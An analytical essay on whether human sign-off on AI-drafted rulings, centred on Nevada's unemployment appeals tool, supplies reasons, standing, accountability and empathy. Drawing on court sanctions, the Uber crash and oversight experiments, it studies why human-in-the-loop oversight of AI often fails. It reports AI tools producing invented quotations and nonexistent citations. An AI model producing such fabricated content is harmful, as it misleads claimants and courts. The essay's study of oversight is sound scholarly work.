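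Wherever the two drafts disagree, that civil servant has to choose, so she can't simply approve what is in front of her. She may still choose the worse draft because better writing makes it more convincing. The scheme also saves less labour than Nevada's, since a person still drafts a decision in every case. Slosser and his colleagues suggest it only for a small set of decisions with many similar precedents, such as land use cases, consumer complaints and some benefits. They admit that holding machines to today's standard could also lock in explanations that were never good enough.

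### Making someone else's reasons your own

If giving reasons required writing them oneself, hardly any American judge would count as giving reasons. Law clerks draft the vast majority of judicial opinions, and judges also borrow heavily from one another, from scholars and from the parties' filings. Re calls these opinions "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that somebody else wrote and a judge then endorsed. He compares a judge's chambers to a studio in which a master manages the apprentices' work and signs the painting.

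Yet authorship still matters to him. People generally think that a judicial opinion carries full authority only if the court itself has adequately justified the result. It isn't enough that a party or a commentator could justify it. The judge has to adopt the text in some way that goes beyond releasing it.

In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, a British appeal judge, described asking ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and putting the resulting paragraph in his judgment. He said he already knew the answer because he had been about to write one to the same effect. If a lawyer had challenged the paragraph the next day, he could have defended it with his own reasons.

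Pasquale mentions a contrasting example from the United States, where the staff of two federal judges used generative AI to draft orders. The orders misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and referred to people who had no part in the case. Someone who knew the case as well as Birss knew his area of law would surely have noticed these errors.

Birss had his answer before he saw the text, and that is the easiest way to adopt reasons one did not write. Re separates the rule, the result and the opinion, and distinguishes judges who settle each alone from those who take guidance on it or delegate it. A judge can decide the rule and the result independently and have a machine write the opinion. In Nevada the result and the explanation arrive in the same document, so a referee who formed no view at the hearing has nothing of her own to compare with the draft.

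Writing a decision also tests it, and a person who only signs skips that test. Roger Traynor, a judge whom Re quotes, called putting a solution into writing "thinking at its hardest". Judges sometimes report that an opinion "will not write", meaning that they could not justify the result they wanted and had to change it. This will happen less often with a model, because it can produce a plausible opinion even for a weak position. A stubborn clerk might also object, but Re expects judges to face fewer such objections when they can turn to a tool that carries out any instruction.

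Dead ends in writing also help to answer the equal opacity argument. A judge may start from a hunch and look for reasons afterwards, but wherever the hunch came from, her ruling depends on those reasons if she would have given it up had they not held. Meeting this test requires much less than explaining what happened in her brain. Birss's paragraph passes, and so does a clerk's draft that a judge reads critically. An unread draft fails, because the referee would have signed it whatever reasons it contained.

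AI can also help people have reasons for their decisions. A judge with a strong but vague moral intuition might find in a generated draft the argument she had been unable to put into words, and Re thinks such an opinion could express her real views better than her own prose. He also thinks a judge may deliberate better than she would have alone if she asks for the strongest arguments on each side before making up her mind, but will deliberate less if she decides in a moment and then orders a justification. He expects judges to often take this second, easier path.

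He doubts that issuing a certain kind of text is enough to change the person who issues it. A judge who writes one courteous opinion after another, suppressing the snide remarks, may become more courteous. If she instead tells her clerks and software to keep every draft polite, her opinions will be just as courteous, but she won't have practised courtesy. The same probably goes for reasons. A referee would learn what she thinks is a good reason for resigning by working through a hundred rulings on resignations, but probably not by signing a hundred drafts.

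### What the person affected is owed

The case for human reasoners has so far rested partly on the errors they prevent, but there may be better ways to prevent them. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a right to have automated decisions explained is either superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that an explanation will sometimes be the only thing that exposes an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

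An agency that took this view of sign-offs could test its tool on thousands of old appeals, publish the error rate, and pay for an independent audit. This might protect claimants better than a referee who reads each draft. The argument is weaker for appeals, though, because Nevada's claimants have already received one decision they think is wrong, and a court that reviews the referee's ruling can't substitute its own view of the facts. Even if the error rate is only two percent, a claimant needs the particular reasons for his decision to find out whether he is in that two percent.

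Some philosophers would add that the agency owes each claimant more than a low risk of error. They hold that the decision-maker also owes him due consideration, which roughly means making a reasonable effort to learn the facts that bear on his case and letting those facts guide her decision. An audit can't do this for her, because it covers the tool's performance over many cases, while due consideration concerns this one. If a referee signs a correct ruling without reading it, the claimant suffers no material harm, but he could still complain that nobody listened to him.

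Susienka makes a related argument about decisions such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for a life-saving treatment. Susienka thinks the people affected deserve someone who appreciates what is at stake for them and who both makes and communicates the decision. This is partly so that someone can be held accountable for mistakes, but Susienka also thinks we have a responsibility for one another, which we outsource when we leave such decisions to AI.

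It is hard to say how far this extends. Few people would feel disrespected because a computer issued their fishing licence. A claimant whose rent depends on the ruling is closer to Susienka's patient than to the angler, but a dispute over a week's benefit is much less serious than a life sentence. The more a decision can damage someone's life, the stronger their claim to consideration seems to be. If human reviewers turned out to make more errors than the tool would alone, Karlan and Kugelberg could fairly ask why that claim should outweigh the extra errors.

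### The least engagement that would do

A person can hold reasons without writing them or reading everything. Pasquale doesn't expect a minister to read every page of a 700-page submission, but he does expect the minister to consider the core arguments and the supporting points that could decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he thinks the government should appoint more decision-makers or parliament should spread the duty among more people.

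A signatory who gives reasons in the full sense therefore has to know at least the main objection to the ruling. Suppose a Nevada draft refuses benefits because the claimant resigned without good cause, but he says his employer had cut his hours by half. Before she signs, the referee should know that he said this. The draft may omit it, since DETR's tool has overlooked information in the file before. She can learn of it from the claimant's own statement, or from the hearing if she remembers it.

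She also has to be able to answer that objection without the tool. She might say that the payslips show his hours falling only after he had given notice. She may look up the dates, as any judge would. But if she has to ask the tool why the cut in hours didn't matter, she will get a plausible answer even if the ruling is wrong, and she will be no better able to assess that answer than she was to assess the draft.

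Finally, she must be ready to refuse. If the payslips had shown that the cut came first, she would have refused to sign, or at least checked whether his claim had some other problem. Without that readiness, she is no more use to the claimant than a signatory under orders to approve, however well she knows his objection.

These conditions would take little time to meet in an easy appeal, where one document settles the matter, but in a disputed one they could take much longer than the three to five minutes that Nevada's IT administrator first allowed. Re suggests a rule that might help, under which a neutral AI tool would write a dissent for every judicial opinion and circulate it before the court decides. A referee who received the best case against each draft would at least know the main objection. She would still have to answer it herself, because a second model could write the rebuttal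 as easily as the first wrote the ruling.

A referee can fail to give her reasons even if she listened carefully and agrees with the result. She may have concluded at the hearing that the claimant lost his job through misconduct, while the draft gives late filing as the reason for refusing him benefits. If she signs it because the outcome is the same, the letter will give a reason that isn't hers, and the claimant will spend his appeal proving that he filed on time.

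## Does a signature supply the standing to decide?

When a referee signs a letter denying a claim, the claimant won't get his money unless he appeals, even if the reasons in the letter aren't the referee's own. He could throw away the same letter from a neighbour, because the neighbour holds no office. The referee's signature therefore seems to give a ruling an authority that good arguments from anyone else could not, even if the referee never read the letter.

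The referee has standing by office, which belongs to whoever the law appoints to decide a kind of case. It doesn't depend on her character, so she can rule on this benefit claim even if she once lied on one of her own.

Moral standing is the right to condemn or punish someone for a wrong, and it belongs to members of the community whose norms the person broke. In *What's So Special About the Criminal Trial?*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff (2023) describes a trial as calling a person to answer to fellow citizens for an alleged public wrong. Long explains in *Responsibility, Authority, and the Community of Moral Agents* that, on Duff's view, a court can do this only if the two sides already share a relationship, which in a country's own criminal law is citizenship. A newspaper reader abroad may know everything about a burglary in Leeds and rightly disapprove of it, but the burglar doesn't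 have to answer to her.

Someone can lose the standing to blame a person but keep the authority to hold them accountable. Lacey and Pickard (2020), in *Why Standing to Blame May be Lost but Authority to Hold Accountable Retained*, imagine a parent who tells an older son to send his little sister to her room if she misbehaves while the parent is out. The son winds her up until she starts throwing things. He can hardly lecture her, since she could fairly reply that he made her do it. But he can still send her to her room, and he would be wrong not to.

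### What a signature does

People can promise, bet or name a ship by saying the right words. The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words*, called such utterances performatives. They aren't true or false, but they can go wrong. He thought the same of any act with a conventional form, spoken or not, so his account also covers signatures. The referee's signature turns a draft into a ruling that the claimant has to accept or appeal.

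Austin lists six conditions for such an act to succeed. An accepted procedure with a conventional effect must exist, and the people and circumstances must be right for it. The participants must carry it out correctly and completely. If the procedure is for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the participants must have them and behave accordingly afterwards.

If the procedure, the people or the execution is wrong, the act misfires and is void. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a new ship and announces a name hasn't named it, because nobody appointed him. If the only fault is in what the participants think or later do, the act is hollow but still takes effect, so a man who promises without meaning to keep his word has still promised.

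In Austin's terms, a sign-off misfires, meaning that it is void, if a clerk with no power to rule signs in the referee's place. A ruling that the referee signs without reading seems only hollow, like Austin's example of a person who gives a verdict of "not guilty" while believing that the accused did it. That verdict is insincere but not void, so on this account the referee's signature on an unread ruling still takes effect.

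That conclusion depends on what counts as part of the procedure. If the law only requires a referee's signature, the unread ruling is valid. If it requires a referee to consider the appeal and then sign, she has skipped a step, and the ruling misfires like a wedding at which only one person says yes. Austin admits that it is often unclear where a procedure begins. Courts have had to settle this for officials who sign other people's work, and have sometimes held such decisions invalid.

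He also distinguishes two kinds of official act that a ruling combines. In an exercise of judgment, someone delivers a finding on the evidence, as a jury does in its verdict. In an exercise of power, someone decides that something is to be so, as a judge does when sentencing. A Nevada referee delivers a finding when she rules that a claimant quit without good cause, and exercises a power when she denies him benefits. She can exercise the power without thinking, because she has it either way. The finding is harder to account for, because if she signs without reading, she puts her name to a finding she never made, whereas the insincere juror at least had a view of the evidence and hid it.

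### Royal assent and jury verdicts

An approval can be valid in Austin's sense without being legitimate, but some institutions that many people regard as legitimate rely on approvals that are almost automatic. In the United Kingdom, a bill that Parliament has passed becomes law only when the monarch assents, and no monarch has refused since 1708. Nobody expects the king to study a tax bill before he approves it. If he studied it and refused because he thought the rates too high, he would cause a constitutional crisis.

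Similarly, when an American jury acquits a defendant, the judge has to enter the verdict, even if she has reviewed the case carefully and is sure he did it. After a guilty verdict, she can acquit him herself if the evidence couldn't support a conviction.

These are probably the best examples for the view that an empty signature can make a decision legitimate. In both cases a real review of the merits would make things worse, because the signatory would be taking over a decision that belongs to somebody else. The comparison is weak for the same reason. Elected members of Parliament debated the bill and voted on it, and twelve sworn jurors heard the witnesses and argued until they agreed. If a clerk slipped a bill that Parliament had never seen into the king's pile, few people would think the king's signature obliged them to obey it.

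The king's assent therefore completes a decision that already has authority. If a panel of three referees heard each Nevada appeal and voted on it, and a senior referee then signed the result without reading it, her signature would also complete a decision that already had authority. With DETR's tool, the referee instead signs a draft written by a language model.

### Who decided, if the model drafted it?

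The model can't fill Parliament's role, because it holds no office and nobody has elected it or sworn it in. Greater accuracy wouldn't change this, since juries don't owe their authority to being the most accurate way of finding facts. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) reports an argument by the philosophers Vallor and Vierkant that AI systems lack more than an appointment. They argue that these systems can neither feel the resentment of the people they affect nor answer to them, and so lack the reciprocal standing that our practices of responsibility require.

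The company that built the system is another candidate, since its staff are people who may have thought hard about what the system should do. Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, considers this for criminal sentencing, where some American courts use COMPAS, a private company's program that scores the risk of reoffending. He accepts that people other than the judge, such as members of a public agency who design the algorithm, could hold the necessary control over sentences if they act for the political community. He thinks a private developer does so only if democratic bodies control its work, which would take strict specifications in the contract. He adds that if a program learns its own rules from data, even its designers may not be responsible for what it recommends.

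Nevada's tool fits this badly because Google built its model for general use. The contract sets a success rate, but no one can work out from that rate how to treat a man who resigned after his employer halved his hours.

Choosing and testing a tool may not give DETR the authority to decide, though DETR might argue that it does. In Walton's example, a firm buys a system that ranks job applicants by how likely they are to become "high performers", a label that the system learned from the firm's old hiring records. The recruiter may override any ranking, and everyone knows that she signed, but nobody at the firm ever decided that this was the right standard for the job. The example is invented, and Walton's article is a preprint that no journal has reviewed. Still, the example is realistic enough to show that an organisation can legally own a decision even though nobody in it made the judgment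 that determined the outcome. An agency that examined and approved the system's rules in advance would have a better claim to authority, although it would still have approved them before this claimant's case arose.

The authority might instead come from earlier decisions. DETR's model draws on past appeals, so a draft might carry the judgment of the referees who decided them. Taylor discusses a similar idea for sentencing, based on the philosopher David Miller's account of how like-minded members of a group share responsibility for what some of them do. If an algorithm punishes certain crimes harshly because most citizens find them despicable, its sentences might count as the citizens' own. Taylor doubts this. He argues that shared responsibility may settle who should pay compensation after a bad sentence, but it doesn't make the sentence the public's decision.

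The earlier referees also judged other people's claims. By contrast, Parliament votes on the same bill that the king approves, and a jury reaches its verdict on the same defendant whose name the judge reads out. Nevada's legislators wrote the unemployment statute and past referees interpreted it, but until the referee considers this man's appeal, nobody with the authority to decide it has done so.

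### Has the judge condemned anyone?

Criminal sentences also raise a question of moral standing, since a sentence normally expresses disapproval as well as taking away someone's freedom. Taylor imagines two judges. Judge Judy weighs each case and chooses the sentence. Judge Joe always follows a program that is exactly as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. Taylor argues that only Judy condemns the people being sentenced.

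Taylor argues that when Judy gives one robber eight years and another four, she expresses the view that the first robbery was worse. Joe may hand down the same sentences by following a program, but he never compared the robberies, so the difference doesn't express any view of his. Taylor thinks Joe is responsible for his general decision to follow the program, but that it would make no sense to ask him to answer for each sentence. If the program had a hidden racial bias, its sentences wouldn't reflect Joe's values.

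Taylor thinks something valuable is lost, because public condemnation shows victims that their community takes their rights seriously. He doesn't claim that this justifies prison. If deterrence or desert already justifies the punishment, the condemnation imposes no further burden on the prisoner.

Critics doubt that a judge has to weigh a sentence to condemn an offender. A judge who imposes a fixed fine on a shoplifter and tells him that he did wrong seems to condemn him, even though she had no choice about the amount. Judges also condemn people under mandatory sentencing laws that they think too harsh. And a president's apology to the victims of a past injustice would still be valid if software had worked out the compensation.

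The fixed fine and the mandatory sentence resemble royal assent. The judge didn't weigh the penalty, but a legislature with the authority to do so did. Taylor accepts that the weighing can happen outside the judge's head, but in Joe's court it may not have happened anywhere. The apology is a closer parallel, but the president decided to apologise and knows what for. The money only accompanies the apology, whereas the number of years in a sentence is the court's main way of expressing how serious the crime was.

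A stronger objection to Taylor is that Joe sat through the trial. He knows what the robber did, may be appalled by it, and can sincerely tell him so before reading out a number he took from a screen. In that case Joe does condemn the robbery, although the number adds nothing to what he thinks of it. Taylor's conclusion that Joe's sentencing isn't condemnatory at all seems too strong. It fits better where the defendant pleaded guilty and the judge signed the recommended sentence without reading the file.

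### Does the state condemn instead?

Perhaps the judge's thoughts don't matter, because the state does the condemning. Duff writes that the criminal court "speaks and acts in our collective name". The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Taylor quotes, allowed that punishment may express the disapproval of those in whose name the authorities inflict it. If an ambassador delivers a note of protest that he privately thinks is silly, or hasn't read, his government has still protested.

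That is a good reason not to look for anger in judges, but somebody in the foreign ministry decided to protest. If software had written the note and sent it to the embassy without anyone at the ministry knowing, other governments might have to treat it as a protest, yet it would be strange to say that the country objected. A state can hold views only through the people who act for it, so appealing to the state still leaves the question of which of them considered the case.

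Duff's discussion of defendants too ill to stand trial makes it even harder to treat condemnation as just an output. In English law, a court can't try someone who has become unable to understand the proceedings. A jury may still find that he did the act, and the court may send him to a psychiatric hospital under restrictions that resemble imprisonment, but it can't convict him. An accurate finding and a coercive order are therefore not enough for condemnation. Duff thinks that a conviction also censures the defendant, which makes no sense if he can't understand it, and that the trial has to call him to answer. He argues that a court wrongs even a guilty person if it convicts him without giving him the time or legal help to defend himself.

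Duff writes about what the accused can do and doesn't discuss judges who ignore the answer, but his argument seems to extend to them. If a court invites a woman to explain why she stole and then signs a sentence that nobody considered adjusting in light of her explanation, the invitation was a pretence.

Lacey and Pickard reject the starting point that a court's job is to blame. They think the function of criminal law is to regulate harmful conduct, and they point to offences for which people are liable without fault. On their view, a court doesn't need standing to blame and can't lose that standing through hypocrisy. It needs legitimate authority, which depends on whether the state as a whole is legitimate. If they are right, Joe's failure to condemn doesn't matter, and he needs only standing by office.

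This helps Joe less than it appears to. Lacey and Pickard want courts to hold offenders responsible in order to help them change, much as a therapist does with a patient, and a judge who doesn't know the case is badly placed to do that. Even bare regulatory authority comes with a task. The boy in their example was told to send his sister to her room if she misbehaved. If he sends her there whenever a phone app recommends it, without checking on her, he isn't doing what his parent asked, even if the app is usually right.

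Paying attention isn't sufficient for moral standing, either. Some philosophers argue that a state which keeps people in severe and unjust poverty loses the standing to condemn them for crimes that the poverty made likely. On this view, a judge can't restore that standing by considering the case carefully.

### The least each kind of standing demands

When standing comes from an office, the purpose of the office determines how closely its holder must engage with a decision. Someone whose job is to ratify another body's decision only has to check that the right body made it in the right way. A judge who receives a jury's verdict can do this in minutes by confirming that the jurors agreed and that the form matches the charges. A referee whose job is to decide appeals may use a draft and agree with every word, but she has to know what the two sides disputed and make up her own mind about it.

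Moral standing to punish someone requires that people who may speak for the community have considered what he did, heard any answer he gave, and judged how serious the offense was. Different people can do different parts of this. A jury can settle what happened, and a legislature can fix the penalty. But if the law leaves the judge a range of two to eight years, the judge has to decide the rest, and should be able to explain to the prisoner why he got six years when another robber got three. The judge can consult a program first and doesn't have to feel indignant.

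Most benefit decisions don't require moral standing, because they condemn no one. A claimant who filed two weeks late has only missed a deadline. But if a referee signs a draft that refuses a claimant on the grounds that he lied about why he left his job, she is accusing him of dishonesty and should at least be able to tell him what the lie was.

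## Can a person who only signs be held accountable?

If a referee signs a draft that wrongly accuses a claimant of lying, the claimant will want someone to answer for it. According to DETR's award entry, that person is the referee, who keeps full accountability for every decision. But an accountable person must answer for the decision, bear the consequences if it was wrong, and be able to prevent the next error. Without that ability, a successful complaint does nothing for later claimants.

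DETR can discipline a referee for a ruling she signed, whether or not she read it. But if she didn't read it, she can't tell the claimant why the ruling found that he lied. She also can't do much to prevent the same error from happening again, because she doesn't know what the model got wrong and has no power to change the model. DETR looks into a draft when a referee disagrees with it, but she signed this one without disagreeing, so the agency won't learn of the error unless the claimant appeals and wins.

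### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for a harm. She must have had control, meaning that her action contributed to the harm and she could have acted otherwise. She must also have known what she was doing, or been in a position to know. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes the neighbour through a fault she had no way of knowing about isn't responsible for the death.

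A referee who has five minutes for each draft and no clear memory of the hearing still has some control, since no ruling takes effect unless she signs it. But that control is hard to use, because if she refuses every draft she can't check in five minutes, she will refuse most of the difficult ones and the backlog will grow again. Her knowledge is also limited. She knows that she is denying a claim but not that she is falsely accusing someone, and she couldn't find that out in the time she has.

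Ignorance doesn't always excuse people, though. If she could have checked the testimony and chose not to, she is responsible for not knowing, and so indirectly for the false accusation. Going by the success rate in Google's contract, she can also expect about one draft in ten to be wrong, so she can't honestly say that the errors surprised her, even though she doesn't know which drafts have them. The director who set her schedule can't say so either, and he could have given her more time.

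Some philosophers argue that a person in the loop can be responsible only if the system explains its recommendations. In their example, a recruiter uses an accredited hiring system that ranks a Black woman low because of her race and sex. He follows the ranking with no sign that anything is wrong. He knows he is rejecting her, but he isn't in a position to know he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible only for the rejection.

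The recruiter is even worse off if he disagrees with the system. Suppose he read the applications first and put the applicant in his top three, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system left her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If he doesn't know its reasons, he can't tell which, and either decision will be arbitrary. These philosophers therefore want systems to give reason explanations, which state the considerations behind a recommendation as a colleague would. If the system listed her postcode and old college, the recruiter might notice that both were standing in for race.

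That would help a recruiter who has already formed his own view, but not a signatory who hasn't. Explanations can even do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, including one in which the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Reason explanations may be necessary for responsibility in some cases, but they don't make up for the signatory's lack of time.

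The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over a whole system of people and machines. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for the results.

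Neither condition requires a signature. A tool that reliably responded to claimants' evidence could satisfy tracking without anyone signing its rulings. A signed ruling fails tracking if the draft ignores the claimant's evidence that his employer halved his hours and the referee doesn't notice, because the result would have been the same whatever the claimant had said about his hours. A referee's name on a ruling doesn't satisfy tracing if the referee doesn't know how the tool tends to go wrong. DETR's director might satisfy it if he knows the test results and accepts that the errors are his responsibility too.

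### Blaming the nearest person

Operators often get blamed even when they lacked control or knowledge. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the nearest human operator protects the technology instead.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was draining cooling water from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

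Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse. But the clogged pipe that workers were trying to fix when the accident began had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. A referee who relies on the draft is in a similar position to the operators, because the draft looks complete even if the tool has left out half the testimony. The comparison also fits a Polish counsellor with five minutes per person, but not a manager who has all afternoon and signs without reading because he would rather do something else.

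Green thinks official policy encourages this misplaced blame. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these documents call for. Oversight rules therefore make flawed tools seem safe enough to use, and let agency leaders and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff, who have little influence over the tools. For example, Austria's public employment service praised the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as objective and precise, but when the public worried about it, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that a person would review.

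In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and pointed out that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he thinks the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility because they chose to put such a tool into use.

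These cases show that leaders can escape blame, but not how often they do. Green's claim about human abilities also seems a little too strong, since the professionals who made their own predictions before using RisCanvi became somewhat more accurate, and Green notes that working in this order can help. People who blame a detective can also blame the chief. In March 2026, after a federal prosecutor signed a brief that contained fabricated quotes, a magistrate judge asked why the entire US attorney's office shouldn't be jointly responsible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*.

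Part of the problem is that a person can be in the loop with little ability to change the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by treating the human as the oracle in an oracle machine, an idealised computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if the answers could lead to different results, and merely stopping the machine doesn't count as a result.

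If the machine asks no real questions, the human can only let it finish or stop it, which they call trivial monitoring. If it asks one question and outputs the human's answer, the human performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the two go back and forth with no fixed limit. A signatory who can only approve or reject is therefore doing trivial monitoring, even though Baum and Laux would count her as a gate. Nevada's referees may rewrite a draft, so on paper they perform an endpoint action, but a referee who has no time to rewrite can only let the draft through or stop it.

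Chiodo and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her, and it did not warn the safety driver until 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone, and was the only one to face criminal liability. Chiodo and colleagues concede that the driver was inattentive, but they also list failures in the software, the workflow and the company's safety culture. They think courts should hesitate to hold the human solely liable, except perhaps for malice or serious negligence.

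They suggest sharing liability, as British judges once did among the employers of workers with a cancer caused by asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused the illness, so each employer paid in proportion to the worker's exposure there. An agency, a vendor and a signatory could divide the cost of a wrong ruling in a similar way, although their shares would be harder to measure than years of employment.

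Chiodo and colleagues also describe what they consider an unavoidable trade-off. The more a person and a system work together, the more the person can improve the result, but the harder it becomes to tell which of them caused a mistake. This is a problem for investigating mistakes, but it matters less for whether the person can answer for the decision. For example, a judge who has passed a draft back and forth with her clerk may forget who first proposed an argument and still be able to defend it.

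### Whether overseers feel responsible

An experiment on drones suggests that people notice when their role has become too small. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people recruited online monitored videos of an autonomous delivery drone. The drone got into trouble in each of ten flights, and participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving one group with all six actions and the others with four, two or one. It never blocked the right action, but in the last flight every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

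People with only one available action felt less morally responsible than people in the other groups. They also felt they had known less and had less to do with the outcome. Yet they decided faster and chose better over the first nine flights. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options. The group with one option could still have refused it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Participants held the developer about equally responsible in every group. The article's abstract reports no change in participants' view of the AI, but its results section reports a significant one.

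The experiment measured how responsible overseers felt, and other people might have blamed them equally in every group. A claimant who loses his rent money, for example, is unlikely to care how many options the referee had. The participants also weren't professionals, and no real drone crashed. Still, the group with one option resembles a signatory who can approve or refuse, and its members refused about as rarely as the field records would suggest.

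People given two options felt as responsible as those given six, but the AI's help hadn't made the choices of those with two significantly better. An office could therefore make its signatories feel responsible by adding a token alternative to the approval screen. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices, which they think make oversight neither effective nor morally responsible.

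### Lawyers who signed unread

Some signatories have plenty of control and could easily have known better. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* was a dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi city over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted its briefs and a local lawyer who vouched for the drafter and whose signature also appeared on the briefs. Both drafters used AI tools without checking the output, and together they cited six cases that don't exist.

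The city's local lawyer had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and he didn't know she was filing these. Withers's local lawyer had discussed the substance of the briefs with her colleague but never checked the citations. Neither local lawyer knew about the AI tools. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026), Judge Sharion Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

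Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into it. This isn't strict liability, because reasonable care protects her. But judges assess her care by what a reasonable lawyer would have done when signing, so sincere trust in a colleague is no defence.

Aycock found that the local lawyers had been careless and the drafters had acted in bad faith. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and the drafters $2,500 and $3,500. She also removed all four from the case, referred them for professional discipline, and barred the drafters from her district's courts for two years. The local lawyers weren't a moral crumple zone, because the drafters were fined more and the local lawyers could have looked up the citations in minutes.

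The order also shows that one part of accountability can be present without the others. Both local lawyers paid the same fine, but the city's could answer only for his habit of letting others use his signature, since he hadn't seen the briefs. After the judge raised the problem, Withers's local lawyer, who knew the arguments, had every citation in her side's filings checked, which turned up more errors, and asked to correct the brief. Though late, this was an attempt to answer for the work and repair it. Some of the consequences fell on the clients, who lost their lawyers and had 60 days to find new ones.

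### Would harsher penalties make people read?

A defender of strict liability would go further than Rule 11 and penalise signatories for every wrong decision they sign, even if they read the file. People who expect to be penalised for mistakes have a reason to look for them. Strict liability would also spare investigators from having to prove who read what, which is difficult because a quick sign-off may follow careful thought. And it would correct the imbalance in blame that Martínez Cristóbal describes. If approving a wrong score had consequences as serious as those of rejecting a right one, approval would no longer be the safe choice.

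Whether penalizing the signatory for errors would work depends on how often errors come to light. Suppose ten drafts in a hundred are wrong, claimants expose one wrong ruling in ten, and each exposed error costs the signatory $1,000. Signing everything unread would cost her $1,000 per hundred drafts on average. Reading them all and catching half the errors would cut that to $500, saving her $5 a draft. If reading takes an extra 25 minutes per draft, few people would do it for $5.

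The incentive to read also shrinks as the tool improves. If only one draft in a hundred is wrong, reading saves the referee 50 cents a file. The penalty would have to rise to $10,000 to restore the original $5, and a referee who read carefully but missed an error would have to pay it too. Punishing only referees who hadn't read would be fairer and, at the original figures, would raise the saving from reading to $10 a file, but investigators would again have to find out who had read.

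Fake citations are better suited to deterrence than most errors, because a judge or opponent can find them by looking up the case. But there is little evidence from the courts on whether deterrence works. Withers's drafter apologised at a hearing in January 2026. Two months later, she submitted two filings with invented authorities to a bankruptcy court in Louisiana, which sanctioned her in April. Aycock didn't fine her until June, so the episode shows that a public hearing didn't deter her, but not whether a fine would have.

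Another federal judge in Mississippi decided that a sanction imposed in 2025 was enough punishment for separate AI errors from around the same time, according to Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations*. A sanction can't deter errors that someone has already made, so that case doesn't show whether sanctions deter errors either. Some judges have gone beyond fines. The law firm Steptoe reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026. But court records include only the fabrications somebody noticed, and they don't show how many lawyers have started checking their citations because of such cases.

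Lawyers who don't have time to read what they sign can also take on less work, which referees and counsellors usually can't do. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, the computer scientist Clyde (2021) argues that an organisation with enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own wouldn't need automation, because they could make the decisions themselves. That goes too far, since checking a draft can be quicker than writing one. But he is right that reviewers often carry responsibility without power, and he wants the executives who run the system and design the review to be held accountable.

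Strict liability makes more sense for the agency than for the referee. If DETR had to compensate every claimant it wrongly refused, it could hire more referees, change the tool, or pay for audits, whichever prevented the most errors for the money. A referee can do none of these. She should still be liable for what was in her power, which includes at least checking any finding that accuses the claimant of something, reporting the errors she finds, and saying when she doesn't have time to check. If she had the time and signed a false accusation unread, she deserves the reprimand. But if she had told DETR that five minutes wasn't enough and it sent her forty more drafts, the director should be the one to give the claimant an explanation.

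## Is empathy possible without reading the case?

DETR's director can still explain a ruling to the claimant after it turns out to be wrong, but empathy has to come before the ruling is made.

People who want a human decision-maker for empathy hope she will notice facts that a file or a score leaves out, show the claimant that somebody listened, and be open to mercy, meaning that she might treat him less harshly than the rules allow. A man might, for example, file his appeal two weeks late because he was in hospital with his dying father, while the AI's draft mentions only that he missed the deadline. A referee who signs the draft without reading the case can't notice why he was late, truthfully tell him that she considered the reason, or decide to excuse him.

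Nevada's referees at least meet the claimant at the hearing, but many signatories never meet the person at all.

### Hearing someone and reading about them

British tribunals provide good evidence on whether hearing a person changes the result. Thomas and Genn (2013), in *Understanding tribunal decision-making*, asked 66 panels to decide the same real appeal during their ordinary working day. A mother had claimed Disability Living Allowance for her ten-year-old son, who had ADHD, and the Department for Work and Pensions had refused the claim. Each panel had a judge, a medical member and a member with expertise in disability. Thomas and Genn chose a finely balanced case so that panels would disagree.

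Some panels received only the original papers. Others also watched a filmed reconstruction of the hearing. The rest received the papers and a letter from the mother containing everything new she had said at the hearing, including details of the boy's violence at home and what he did at night.

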